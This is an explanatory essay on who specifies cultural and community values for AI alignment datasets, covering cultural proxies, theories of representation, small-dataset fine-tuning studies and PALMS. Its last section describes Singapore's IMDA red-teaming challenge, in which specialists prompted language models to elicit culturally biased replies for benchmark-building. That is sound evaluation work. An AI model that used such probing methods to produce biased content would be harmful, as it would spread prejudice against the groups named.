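# Who specifies cultural and community values for AI alignment datasets, and how expert-led collection shapes them

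## What a cultural values dataset is and who makes it

A cultural values dataset is a collection of examples, ratings or rules that records what a community considers good, proper or important, in a form AI developers can use. It is one kind of alignment dataset, which developers use to train a model towards desired behaviour or to test for it.

Researchers build these datasets largely because language models reflect the values of some societies better than others. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reviews a comparison of five OpenAI GPT models with national surveys. All five gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming another country in the prompt brought the answers closer to that country's survey results in most cases, but did not remove the bias.

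Correcting a model's cultural lean requires someone to specify which values it should reflect. That could be anyone from credentialed experts to a sample of ordinary community members. Whoever does it has to turn values that people live by and argue about into entries in a dataset.

### Culture, values and facts

Most dataset builders take culture to mean, broadly, the ideas, practices and expectations that people in a group share and that set them apart from other groups. Social scientists still dispute the definition. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) write in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* that people know their own culture mostly by intuition and struggle to put it into words, as they must when contributing to a dataset.

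A value is a standard by which people judge what is good or right and justify what they do. Values differ from knowledge about a culture, and a model can do well on the knowledge but badly on the values. Anyone can look up where in Singapore the Merlion is, but not whether a daughter should turn down a job abroad to look after her father. In the Stanford lecture *Culture and Values*, Yang illustrates the difference with a recipe for kale chips. Adapting the recipe to a culture's local ingredients takes shared knowledge, while asking why anyone in that culture would want kale chips at all is a question about aims and values.

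A cultural values dataset can fall into essentialism, which means treating a group as having a fixed set of defining traits that all its members share. Anthropologists have long objected to this, and an entry such as "Singaporeans look after their parents" comes close to it. A dataset can also record what people do without recording what it means. Thick description is Clifford Geertz's term for an account that gives both an act and its meaning in context. His example was the wink and the twitch, which are the same movement of the eyelid, though only the wink communicates anything. Similarly, a monthly bank transfer to one's mother might express devotion or be a way to avoid visiting, and a record of the transfer alone doesn't show which.

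What a person endorses (a personal value) is also distinct from what that person thinks the community expects (a perceived community value). In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked participants in four Asian cultures to report each separately. For the community, participants reported what people around them broadly recognise or expect today, even if they disagreed with it. For themselves, they reported their own priorities and left the mainstream view out. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. Most projects never ask informants which kind of value they are reporting, so a dataset can mix the two and nobody can separate them afterwards.

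### How a statement about values reaches a model

A language model begins as a program that predicts the next word. In pretraining, developers run it over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. The model also picks up whatever values the text contains. In post-training, developers refine the model for particular purposes. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international expert review, describes a growing focus on this stage. Cultural values datasets are mostly used in post-training. A statement about values can take four forms.

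An entry in a cultural values dataset can be a training example, which pairs a question with the answer the developer wants. In supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training in *Value Drifts* (2025), the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make answers of that kind more likely.

An entry in a cultural values dataset can be a preference label, which records which of two replies to the same question a rater thought was better. The developer may use many such labels to train a second model that scores replies, then train the language model to produce replies that score highly (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or may train the language model directly on the pairs. But people prefer replies for many reasons besides their values. When Yao and colleagues examined written feedback from conversations about values and controversies, only 11.4% of it gave agreement with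 a reply's values as a reason, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness.

A value can be recorded as a written rule. Some developers have a model judge replies against a list of principles, while others turn the rule into training examples. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), researchers wrote a specification for each of 66 values, and a model generated 5,000 training examples from each one. Whoever writes such a specification indirectly decides what thousands of examples will contain.

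Finally, it can be a test item, which the developer keeps out of training and uses to compare the model's answers with people's. The item's wording affects how the model answers. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) observe in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* that survey-style questions often draw neutral or cautious replies, so they rewrite the questions as concrete dilemmas.

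### One question from start to finish

The fictional story below is about what an adult child owes an ageing parent, and it follows steps that projects commonly take. Yao and colleagues use the same topic in the sample entry they show participants, which describes looking after one's parents as a family duty that Singaporean society encourages.

A developer writes the question: "My father is 78 and can't live alone any more. I have a job offer abroad. What do I owe him?" A 45-year-old woman in Singapore answers it. She is an informant, meaning the team treats her answer as evidence of what the community believes. She reports that relatives would expect her to stay and take her father in. She herself thinks paying for good care and calling every evening would be enough. She adds that nobody would ask her brother the same question.

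A rater then has to label her answer "strong duty", "some duty" or "no duty". The rater is told to record the community's view, so he or she chooses "strong duty". The remark about the brother fits none of the options and is not recorded. Four other informants also answer, and of the five labels, three are "strong duty" and two are "some duty". The developer uses the majority label, "strong duty". A writer then writes a model answer to match, and the developer trains on it.

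Months later, a user asks the chatbot a similar question. It replies that adult children in Singapore are expected to care for their parents at home, and suggests declining the job. The user takes this as a fact about the country. Nobody involved was careless, but the answer is based on what three people thought their neighbours expected, reduced to one of three options.

### The people and what each decides

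Six kinds of people can have a hand in a dataset like this one.

| Role | Who this is | What this person decides about the question on parents |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The researcher or company that builds the dataset or trains the model | Which community and topics to cover, how to combine labels, what to train on |
| Cultural consultant | An anthropologist or other specialist who advises on categories, questions and guidelines | Whether "parent" includes parents-in-law; whether "duty" is the right word at all |
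| Expert rater | Someone with professional knowledge of the culture who writes, labels or judges items | Which answer counts as right for the community |
| Community mediator | Someone with ties to both the community and the research team | Whom to approach, and how to translate and explain the question |
| Community member | Someone who belongs to the group, whether or not an expert | What to report, and in some projects which questions deserve asking |
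| Crowdworker | Someone who does short paid tasks, usually online | Which of the offered labels fits best |

One person may fill several of these roles, and many projects leave some unfilled. Orlowski and colleagues criticize current practice for sidelining human expertise in a field that social scientists have studied for decades. Some teams replace the informants with software. *CAReDiO* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a method for generating cultural training data, uses a language model to play 15 ordinary people, three cultural experts and three cross-cultural researchers, and chooses examples by their combined scores. Human annotators from the cultures checked the quality of the output afterwards.

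The developer and the consultant specify values through the choices they make before any informant answers a question. The three labels in the fictional case all measure how much duty a child has. None of them can record the view that duty depends on how the parent behaved, that it differs for sons and daughters, or that the state should provide the care. An informant who holds one of those views will still be given a label, which will misrepresent that view.

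Czolgowski and Iyasele measured how well three models fitted people in China, Slovakia and the United States with a single survey question, which asked how important God is in one's life on a scale from 1 to 10. They considered questions on homosexuality and abortion but set them aside, partly because models are more likely to refuse to answer those. This was a reasonable choice, but it means their results measure "cultural misalignment" only by religiosity. A model could closely match a country's answers about God while misrepresenting its views on what children owe their parents.

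### PALMS, the early demonstration

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), at OpenAI, showed in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* that a small amount of text can shift a model's values. They worked with versions of GPT-3 from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They chose eight categories of sensitive topic, including health, political opinion and relationships, and wrote a position for each. They then wrote 80 questions. Seventy covered subjects such as history, science and government policy, and ten targeted categories where the model had done poorly (for example, "What makes a person beautiful?"). They hired a professional writer to write the answers, each between 40 and 340 words long. The writer worked from outlines for the ten targeted questions, and Solaiman and Dennison checked the other answers and altered them to fit their positions.

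Three outside evaluators rated the outputs from 1 to 5 for agreement with the positions, without knowing which model had produced each one. The models trained on the 80 texts scored higher in every category, and the gain grew with model size. Solaiman and Dennison also trained control models on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia. On an automatic measure of toxic language, these scored between the original and the values-targeted models, so training on well-written prose explains only part of the improvement. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart in the training set, which suggests that the training generalized beyond the 80 answers.

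The evaluators, however, scored agreement with Solaiman and Dennison's positions, not whether any community held them. Solaiman and Dennison drew the positions from US law and international human rights law, described them as reflecting "one cultural lens", and disclaimed universal validity. Their position on relationships, including family, is that the model should support standards that the people involved agree on, and should treat those standards as dependent on culture and personal needs. In the case of the daughter with the job offer, this makes her duty something that she and her father negotiate. Many people who believe in filial duty would say that it binds her without anyone's agreement. The position therefore favors one view of duty over another, and it would be hard to write one that did not. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge this in their notes on injustice, remarking that "lack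 of a position is still a position."

*The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) argues that the values and experience of the engineers, writers and evaluators all affect the result of such a process. Yang presents PALMS to students and later asks who decides on the target culture. In PALMS, two employees of the company that made the model decided.

### How far small datasets steer newer models

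Small datasets still work, but later experiments show side effects that PALMS did not measure. Czolgowski and Iyasele divided survey respondents into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. They compared each group's answers on the importance of God, on a scale of 1 to 10, with a model's answers when it played a member of that group. They measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the share of answers that would have to move along the scale by how far they would have to move. They divided the result by its maximum of 9, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible score. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% answered 10. Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, answered 5 nine times out of ten, which gave a distance of 0.365.

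They then trained Bielik on the answers that its five worst-fitting groups had given to other survey questions. The training used fewer than 1,200 pairs and took 15 minutes on one graphics processor. It reduced the misfit on the God question by 16.8%, and the fit improved for all five groups. But after the training, the worst-fitting groups were elderly Chinese people instead of elderly Americans.

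*Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) trained six models on the answers of only 20 respondents from each of 14 countries, which raised the models' match with survey answers by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100. It also scored how differently each model answered when it played people from different countries. Real respondents score 37.9 on that scale. The models scored above 17 before training and below 11 after it, and one fell to 0.5. The researchers had deliberately chosen varied answers for the training set, so a lack of variety among the informants doesn't obviously explain the drop. Training can remove disagreement from a model's answers even when the dataset records it faithfully.

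The size of the effect also depends on what the trained model is compared with. In the *CAReDiO* experiments by Yao and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model reached its best score on one test with about 100 examples per culture. Training on the full dataset raised GPT-4.1's average score across the tests from 61.1 to 73.4, but telling GPT-4.1 to play a member of the culture, without the training, raised it to 72.4. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score about three points more than the instruction did, so small models seem to gain more from training. GPT-5, which the team could not train, scored 74.1 with the instruction alone.

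These experiments used GPT-4.1 or open models of at most 27 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026. Their scores come largely from multiple-choice questions. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that gains in cultural alignment do not reliably improve performance on culture-related tasks. For example, a model could match the Singapore survey on duty to parents and still give the daughter poor advice.

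## Choosing the community and who may speak for it

A developer who wants a model to match survey answers from Singapore has already chosen Singapore as the community, and therefore whose views can count. The developer also has to decide who may speak for that community, which is harder because no one in a dataset project is elected to represent it.

### What stands in for a culture

No register lists people by culture, so researchers group them by a cultural proxy, a measurable label such as nationality or language. In *CultureMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 375 papers on culture in language technology and concluded that dataset builders rely more on coarse proxies than on established social science frameworks.

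Language is the dominant proxy in work on multilingual systems, according to *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026). It is convenient because every text is written in a language, whereas users seldom mention their religion or where they grew up. But it is also imprecise. The paper gives the example of a question in Spanish, which could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. These people differ in their beliefs about health and in the care they can get.

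If the 45-year-old informant from the story about the ageing father were a Hindu of Tamil descent who spoke English at home, each proxy would group her with different people.

| Proxy | Who joins her in the group | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Every citizen of Singapore, of any religion or first language | The Indonesian care worker who lives with her neighbour's father; cousins who emigrated and changed passports |
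| Ethnicity | People of Tamil descent in Singapore, Chennai and London | Class and generation; in-laws of other descent who share her views |
| Language | Everyone who speaks English at home, including most Texans | Nearly everything that distinguishes her family from a Texan one |
| Religion | Hindus from Nepal to Trinidad | How observant she is; relatives who have left the faith |
| Self-identification | Whoever names the same community as she does | People whom others treat as members but who reject the label |

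Governments often define ethnic categories for their own purposes. Singapore's government sorts citizens into Chinese, Malay, Indian and Others, so "Indian" includes Sikhs and Gujaratis as well as Tamils. Letting informants identify themselves avoids imposing a label, but the developer still writes the list of options, and an informant's answer may change with the topic. She might think of herself as Hindu when discussing funerals and as Singaporean when discussing exams.

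Proxies for a community also differ in how they affect a model's answers. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared prompts in a user's native language with prompts in English, naming the user's country in both. In the native language, Claude's answers moved further towards collectivist values, while Gemini's seemed to favour personal autonomy more. A developer who tests a model's grasp of Japanese culture by writing in Japanese may therefore get a different result from one who writes "I am from Japan" in English.

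### The argument against equating nations with cultures

In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined about 20 cultural benchmarks and faulted six for treating countries as cultures. They also criticized the use of units coarser than a country, such as SeaExam's single label for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

The anthropologists Gupta and Ferguson made the underlying argument in *Beyond "Culture"* (1992), which attacks the assumption that the world divides into separate places, each with its own people and culture. This assumption doesn't fit people who live across borders. Gupta and Ferguson ask, for example, what "the culture" is of farm workers who spend half the year in Mexico and half in the United States. The assumption also fails to account for differences within a country. Calling these differences "subcultures" acknowledges them but still treats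 the dominant culture as the standard.

Gupta and Ferguson's deeper objection is that the assumption treats cultures as having started out separate and then come into contact, when contact may have produced their differences. They give the example of the !Kung, a San-speaking people of the Kalahari whom anthropologists had often described as isolated foragers surviving from an earlier age. Edwin Wilmsen, whose work they draw on, found that San-speaking people had interacted with their neighbours for as far back as the evidence goes, and had often kept cattle. San speakers became an underclass in a regional economy, and their apparent isolation was a recent result of dispossession. A dataset entry describing foraging as the ancient tradition of the San would present an outcome of colonial history as a cultural value.

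This argument refutes the idea that nations are natural containers of culture. A country may still be useful as a rough grouping, since people inside an arbitrary border might come to hold similar values. Not all communities want to drop the national label, either. As Gupta and Ferguson acknowledge, the idea of a homeland has held displaced people together and strengthened anticolonial movements.

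### How much variation lies within countries

A country is a useful proxy for values only if its people hold similar values that differ from those held elsewhere. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, tested this by pooling 558 studies that used Geert Hofstede's framework. The framework scores people on their acceptance of unequal power, their individualism, their unease with uncertainty, and how far they put competition and success above care and relationships. About 80% of the variation in these scores was within countries rather than between them.

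If the same split held among individuals and their scores followed a bell curve, a random person from the lower-scoring of two typical countries would outscore a random person from the other about 31% of the time.

Other estimates of country's influence are even lower. Taras and colleagues cite a reanalysis of Hofstede's own data, in which country of residence accounted for between 1% and 7% of the variation in answers to survey questions. Hofstede himself reported 4.2%. These figures are probably lower partly because they come from individual people's answers to single questions. Each data point in the pooled studies was the average of a whole sample, such as a group of students or managers, and an average hides the differences between the people in it.

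Both kinds of figure can overstate how much compatriots disagree. Some people misread a question or answer carelessly, and all of that noise counts as variation within countries. If 20 of every 100 units of variation lie between countries and another 30 are noise, the true share between countries is 20 out of 70, or 29%. Taras and colleagues also merged some countries into regions because they had too little data on them. They coded the Arab countries as one unit, so any difference between Egypt and Morocco counted as variation within a country.

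The split also depends on the value. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three sets of surveys, the largest covering almost 85,000 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere rated values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence as highly important. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for measuring culture as something a group shares.

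In Schwartz's scheme, honouring one's parents and elders is a conformity value, so the nation is unusually likely to be a workable unit for collecting values on the question about the ageing father. A developer who tested a national dataset on that question alone would be too confident about how well it covers other questions.

### Where the nation is still a useful unit

The nation is a useful choice of community for questions involving laws and public institutions, even where its people disagree. Singapore's Maintenance of Parents Act lets parents aged 60 or over who can't support themselves claim maintenance from their children. A chatbot advising the daughter should take this law into account whatever her religion and whatever her neighbours think of it. Some everyday conventions, such as currency, are also standard throughout a country. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply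 It When Responding* (2026) uses countries as proxies for cultures, and its researchers could collect a single correct answer for such conventions.

People in the same country may also come to hold similar values because they share schools, media and political systems, which have mostly stopped at the border. Taras and colleagues present this argument but counter that migration and international media have weakened the effect, and that many colonial borders never followed ethnic lines. Britain, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience.

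*On "Nationology"* offers a more ambitious defence of studying nations. It argues that culture is collective by definition, so variation among individuals is no objection, and that averaging many people's answers removes random noise and reveals the central tendency towards which a nation socialises its members. Averaging does remove random noise, but many differences within a country aren't random. If families expect daughters to stay and sons to send money, the average of the two is a duty that nobody has. An average can therefore describe a nation well enough to compare it with others and still be a bad basis for advising anyone who lives there.

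Giving a model a country label carries a further risk. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) points out that naming a country can move a model's answers towards what people there think or towards what others say about them. A developer who sees the answers change needs survey data to tell which has happened.

A sensible compromise is to use the nation for law, benefits and currency, and to combine it with other labels for values. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend something similar, with nationality as one layer among several. Adding labels makes recruitment harder. Five religions, three generations and two sexes make 30 groups in a single country, and 20 informants in each would mean finding 600 people. Most projects can't afford that, so they ask a few people to represent much larger groups.

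### What it means to stand for a group

Gupta and Ferguson criticise Marjorie Shostak's *Nisa*, the life history of a !Kung woman. They grant that Nisa appears in it as an individual, but object that Shostak uses her mainly as a specimen of "the !Kung". AI datasets use their labellers in a similar way, but include less about their lives. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that 16 of the benchmarks they examined treat individual annotators as representatives of a culture.

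Michael Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2010) helps to show who is responsible for this. In Saward's account, representation begins when somebody claims to an audience that a person or thing stands for a group. The claim includes a description of the group, which may be inaccurate. In the story about the ageing father, the rater only picked one of three options. The developer made the claim by filing the result under "Singapore", and the audience was whoever downloaded the dataset. Saward holds that a claim gains legitimacy when the people it concerns accept it, but in this case those people never heard of it.

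Linda Alcoff, in *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), doubts that anyone can describe other people without also speaking for them, because a description of what they need or believe affects how third parties see them and what happens to them. The same doubt applies if a developer says that the labeller merely describes Singaporeans. The labeller may record "people here expect children to stay" as a description, but a chatbot trained on it can easily present it to users as advice.

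So the labeller needs some entitlement to speak for the group. There are four possible grounds: the group authorised them, they are accountable to it, they resemble its members, or they know a lot about it. Projects often don't distinguish between these. Chakraborty and colleagues, for example, classify datasets by how people made them and put "cultural experts or native speakers" in a single category, although an expert may have learnt about the culture from outside and a native speaker may never have studied it.

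### Authorisation by the group

A group authorises someone by giving that person the right to speak for it in advance, for instance through an election or a customary appointment. Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), traces the view of representation as authorisation to Thomas Hobbes. She calls it formalistic because it covers how someone becomes a representative but not whether that person does the job well.

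This justification doesn't apply to labellers. A labeller contracts with the developer, and agreeing to do a task doesn't mean the community chose them for it. Some projects give participants a screening test, but passing it means only that the developer chose them.

Many people speak for groups without being elected. Wendy Salkin's *Speaking for Others* (2024) is about these informal representatives, from Martin Luther King Jr. to the neighbour who speaks up at a school board meeting. On her account, people become informal representatives when an audience treats them as speaking for a group, even if they don't want the role or know they have it. The role brings duties, including consulting the people they speak for.

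Labellers fit the description oddly well, since an audience takes their answers as a community's. But they can't carry out the duties, because they are usually anonymous, don't know what the developer will do with their answers, and have no way to consult anyone. It seems fairer to place those duties on the developer, who gave labellers the role.

### Accountability to the group

Accountability comes afterwards, when the group can demand an explanation from its representative and punish or replace them if the explanation is bad. Pitkin counts this as formalistic too, since a rule about what happens at the end of a term doesn't specify what representatives should do during it.

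Labellers are accountable to the company that commissions their work rather than to the community they are meant to represent. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) draws on studies of annotation work in which heavy workloads and strict quality checks can lead to unpaid overtime. Annotators in these conditions tend to put what they take to be the requester's norms ahead of their own views. A Singaporean labeller who suspects that an American company wants to hear about filial duty has a financial reason to mention it, and hiring more labellers from Singapore won't remove that incentive.

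Alcoff uses accountability in a looser sense that fits this situation better. She asks speakers to remain open to criticism and to consider the effects of their words on the people concerned. A developer could meet that standard by publishing the entries in a language the community reads and correcting or removing those that members successfully challenge, although the community still couldn't remove a labeller.

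Inviting comments isn't enough to give the public influence. Peter and Devlin describe a project in which about 1,000 Americans contributed to an alternative set of principles for Anthropic's models. Anthropic acknowledged that the public's principles overlapped little with its own, but it adopted only one that the public had voted for.

### Likeness to its members

Someone may also stand for a group by resembling it. John Adams wanted a legislature to be a portrait of the people in miniature, and Pitkin calls this idea descriptive representation. She objects that it concerns what representatives are and ignores what they do. It also leaves open which resemblances matter, since a parliament could match the nation's mix of ages and still include no tenants.

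However, Pitkin allows that likeness suits one task, supplying information about absent people. Labelling is closer to that than to passing laws, so this argument for likeness applies better to datasets than to parliaments. But it applies only to sets of labellers, because a single labeller can't resemble a group whose members disagree. The informant in the story is a daughter, for example, and her brother would have described the same father differently.

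A shared trait can also hide other differences. Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò's *Elite Capture* (2022) describes how the better-placed members of a group come to control resources or attention meant for the whole group. He criticizes the habit of deferring to whoever in the room belongs to a disadvantaged group, because getting into the room took advantages that most of the group lacks.

To label data, a person needs a reliable internet connection, a way to receive payment and often enough English to follow the instructions. A retired hawker who raised four children in Tamil is therefore left out, and a graduate who shares her nationality answers for her. A developer who records only nationality will count this as good representation. Táíwò advises paying less attention to deferring correctly to the people who are present, and more to building arrangements that serve those who aren't.

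### Knowledge of the group

Of the four grounds, knowledge carries over most easily because it doesn't depend on anyone's consent. A person who has studied how families in Singapore arrange elder care has that knowledge whether or not the families chose her to speak for them. Developers who hire academic experts, as one team did in Singapore, rely mainly on this ground.

Pitkin's discussion of expertise suggests its limits. The more we think a question has a correct answer that a specialist can find, the less reason the specialist has to consult anybody. This reasoning fits questions like "What does the law require?" and "Who usually moves in with whom?" But members disagree about "What should a daughter do?" and an outsider has no special authority on it, so an expert who knows what members think still isn't entitled to settle the question for them.

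Experts can also share a mistake. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* cites research on national character in which raters agreed with one another about a nation's typical personality, but their ratings did not match the average of its people's measured traits. If three experts all report that Singaporeans are dutiful, they may have independent evidence or may have absorbed the same stereotype. Asking each expert for the source, place and date of what they know helps to tell which.

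A labeller whom the group didn't choose and can't remove can still resemble its members and know their culture, but isn't authorised by the group or directly accountable to it. Likeness and knowledge are enough for a dataset that reports what certain people said or did, but not for one that the developer presents as the community's own instructions to a model.

### Minorities within a community

A developer who takes authorisation seriously will probably go to a recognised leader. That can make matters worse for women, dissenters, the young and emigrants, because leaders often hold their position under rules that these people had no part in making. Susan Moller Okin, in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), argued that when a state negotiates with a cultural group, women need full representation, especially younger women, since older women often have a stake in upholding the existing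 order. By the same reasoning, a team that adds a respected older woman to its panel may still miss the views of younger women.

If a community regards people who reject a teaching as having left, a survey of its members will find that everybody accepts the teaching, because the membership rule excludes dissenters. A developer can check for this by also asking former members and labeling their answers as coming from that group.

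Young people may know what their elders expect but plan to do something else. Emigrants may know what people expected when they left. Gupta and Ferguson mention the prerevolutionary Tehran that Iranians have recreated in Los Angeles. That community has its own values, but it is a poor guide to Tehran today. Emigrants are also the easiest members to recruit, since many AI laboratories are in places with large diasporas. Their answers belong in a dataset, along with where they live and when they moved there.

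Leaders are still needed because they often know the teachings best, and some communities have rules about who may speak on sacred matters. A foreign company that bypasses them in favor of dissidents whose views it finds most agreeable has chosen the community's representatives itself. It is safer to ask both leaders and dissidents and keep their answers separate.

### A religious minority represented in four ways

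Imagine a religious minority of 50,000 people in one country. A developer puts the question about the ageing father to four sources in turn.

A cleric says that a child must care for a parent at home. An anthropologist who spent two years with families in one town reports that most of them hired a helper and still called this caring for a parent at home. An advocacy group says that the community looks after its own, a claim it also makes when lobbying for public funds. Of twenty lay members, eleven would stay with the parent, six say it depends on what their siblings do, and three would take the job abroad.

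| Source | Authorised by the group? | Accountable to it? | Like its members? | What does the source know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleric | Only to lead worship and rule on doctrine | Weakly: his superiors can remove him, but members can only leave | In faith, but not in age, sex or position | The teachings, and what people admit to clergy |
| Anthropologist | No: families let her study them, not speak for them | No: she answers to her university and profession | No | How families in one town behaved while she was there |
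| Advocacy group | By its 900 paying members | To those members, who elect its board, and in practice to donors | Its staff are mostly graduates in the capital | Law, discrimination and public debate |
| Twenty lay members | No | No | The closest of the four, if the developer recruits beyond the congregations | Their own lives, and what people around them expect |

All four answers can be true because they concern different things. The cleric describes the teaching, the anthropologist describes the practice, the advocacy group states a public position, and the lay members state their own intentions. Storing any one of these answers as "the community's value" would be a mistake.

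The best source depends on the entry. The cleric is the right person to ask about doctrine. The anthropologist and the lay members are better sources on family life, and each can expose gaps in the other's account. The anthropologist's fieldwork covered one town, and a random sample of twenty members would miss a view held by one member in ten about 12% of the time.

None of the four can give the developer the community's permission to advise its members on their families. The advocacy group comes closest, but it can speak for only 900 people out of 50,000. Consulting all four would tell the developer more about the community, but it still wouldn't provide that permission, because knowing or resembling a community doesn't give anyone the authority to consent for it.

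### Questions to answer in writing

A dataset builder can settle most of this before recruiting anyone, and publish the answers with the data.

1. Which proxy defines the community, and whom does it exclude that members would include?
2. For which topics is that proxy a good fit, and what evidence supports this?
3. Who chose the informants, and could the community have refused them?
4. If a group authorised someone to speak, on which subjects did it do so?
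5. Who pays the informants, and what might they think the payer wants to hear?
6. How do the informants differ from the rest of the community in age, sex, class, education and place of residence?
7. How does each informant know what he or she reports, and as of what year?
8. Which members would object to the recognised leader's answer, and has anyone asked them?
9. Can a reader tell whether an entry records a teaching, a common practice, an organisation's position or one person's view?
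10. Where can a member challenge an entry, and who has to reply?

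## Asking experts to specify the values

Asking someone who already studies a community is often the quickest way to learn about it. Some projects use the same few experts as cultural consultants and as raters, so those experts' assumptions shape both the questions and the answers.

### The case for experts

When developers collect a lot of cultural data without saying what it should achieve, what cultural alignment means depends on whatever the model learns from that data. Orlowski and colleagues argue that current projects do this, using uneven data collected without a theory of culture. They compare culture to a fractal, a shape that shows new detail however closely one looks, so more data never captures all of it. Social scientists deal with this by studying one context at a time. *Taming Cultural Fractals*, a shorter version of the argument by Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, suggests that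 developers do the same, and gives Indonesian business culture and Vietnamese family dynamics as examples.

They consider three conditions necessary for cultural alignment. Each applies fairly concretely to the question about the ageing father.

1. The model represents the particular context in which people will use it. Here that might be elder care in Singaporean families.
2. The model can produce "thick outputs", replies that do what Geertz's thick description does. If the daughter mentioned sending money home, the reply would cover what the money might mean to her father.
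3. The reply reflects the context and intent that the user stated or implied. The daughter asked what she owes her father, so a list of nursing homes would miss the point.

Under the third condition, cultural alignment is a property of a particular exchange, so Orlowski and colleagues consider general benchmarks insufficient. They want ethnographic evaluation instead, including user feedback and studies of how people use the models in real settings.

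This argument is theoretical, with no experiment showing that expert-built datasets produce better replies. The third condition also limits what experts can decide. If users give a reply its cultural meaning, as Orlowski and colleagues hold, the daughter can judge better than an anthropologist whether the reply fits her situation. Their argument therefore supports using experts' methods, such as interviews and long observation, more than it supports relying on experts' judgments. They also propose training raters to reward culturally grounded replies, but these raters might come to prefer any reply that sounds like anthropology.

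### The Singapore red teaming challenge

In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a state agency that promotes and regulates digital technology, organised a search for cultural bias in four language models. It worked with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The exercise was a form of red teaming, or deliberately looking for a system's faults, and IMDA planned to build benchmarks from the results.

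Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the two organisers, explain the reasoning behind it in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. They cite the criticisms that in-house tests favour the developer's own list of harms over those users might name, and that popular lists are too general to apply in a particular society.

The organisers therefore had people from each country define the harms. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), partner institutes in nine Asian countries helped identify 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, an average of six per country. The partners included four universities, state agencies in Indonesia and Thailand, and the South Korean internet company NAVER. IMDA describes the groups as representative but acknowledges that so few people may not fully represent the diversity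 within a country.

### Three concerns per country

The specialists met in two online workshops before the test. IMDA based the discussion on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a test of social biases relevant to English speakers in the United States. IMDA asked for at least ten examples of bias and supplied nine categories: gender, age, national identity, race or ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation, socio-economic status, geography and disability. The specialists then voted on the categories that most concerned them in their own countries, and IMDA published the top three for each country.

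The specialists could choose categories that weren't on the list. India's team ranked caste first, although neither BBQ nor IMDA had a category for it. South Korea's team chose physical appearance, which was already in BBQ but which IMDA had left off the list it gave the specialists. IMDA still described the category as unique to South Korea.

Gender, geography and socio-economic status each ranked in the top three in five countries. Sexual orientation and disability did not rank in the top three in any country. Five of the country entries also include concerns outside the top three.

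| Country | Top three, in order | Also raised |
|---|---|---|
| China | National identity, geography, gender | An expression for elderly people who fake injuries to get money |
| Indonesia | Socio-economic status, geography, religion | The association of LGBT people with AIDS and immorality |
| Singapore | Race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status | Preferential treatment of white employees; the view that Indian expatriates are entitled or rude |
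| South Korea | Gender, geography, physical appearance | Assumptions about people's politics based on sex, age and region |
| Thailand | National identity, socio-economic status, geography | Insults for ethnic Chinese and for poor white people; a term for transgender or effeminate men |

The specialists in Indonesia knew about bias over sexual orientation and described it. South Korea's team mentioned less favourable attitudes to people who use wheelchairs or hearing aids, but put them under physical appearance. A limit of three probably disadvantages small groups, because a bias can severely harm a few people without anyone considering it a leading national concern.

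IMDA reports that the specialists reached consensus quickly because they knew their countries well, though similar careers could have had the same effect.

The ranking also hides differences in what a category means. China and Thailand both chose national identity. The Chinese examples were about how Westerners see Chinese people, while the Thai examples included expressions that mock other Thais as ignorant or narrow-minded. A benchmark that combined the two would mix different kinds of prejudice.

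For the test, the organisers reduced the biases to five categories: gender; geography or national identity; race, religion or ethnicity; socio-economic status; and "unique challenges", an open category that included caste, appearance and age. Participants could still report bias against disabled people under this last category, but IMDA's tables give only a single total for it, so they don't show how often disability came up.

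### Who decided what was harmful

When a specialist flagged a reply as biased, an annotator decided whether to accept it. Annotators had half a day of training, which included difficult cases on the border between fact and social prejudice. They then chose between harmful and not harmful.

They also had to enforce the rules of the competition. A submission earned points only if the exchange could have happened naturally and took no more than three prompts. The prompt also had to make clear, through names, holidays or other references, that its writer came from a non-Western country. An annotator who rejected a submission therefore didn't necessarily find the reply harmless.

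In person, the specialists flagged 2,209 replies, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them (60.4%). In a later online round, 308 participants from seven countries flagged 3,104 replies, and annotators accepted 1,887 (60.8%).

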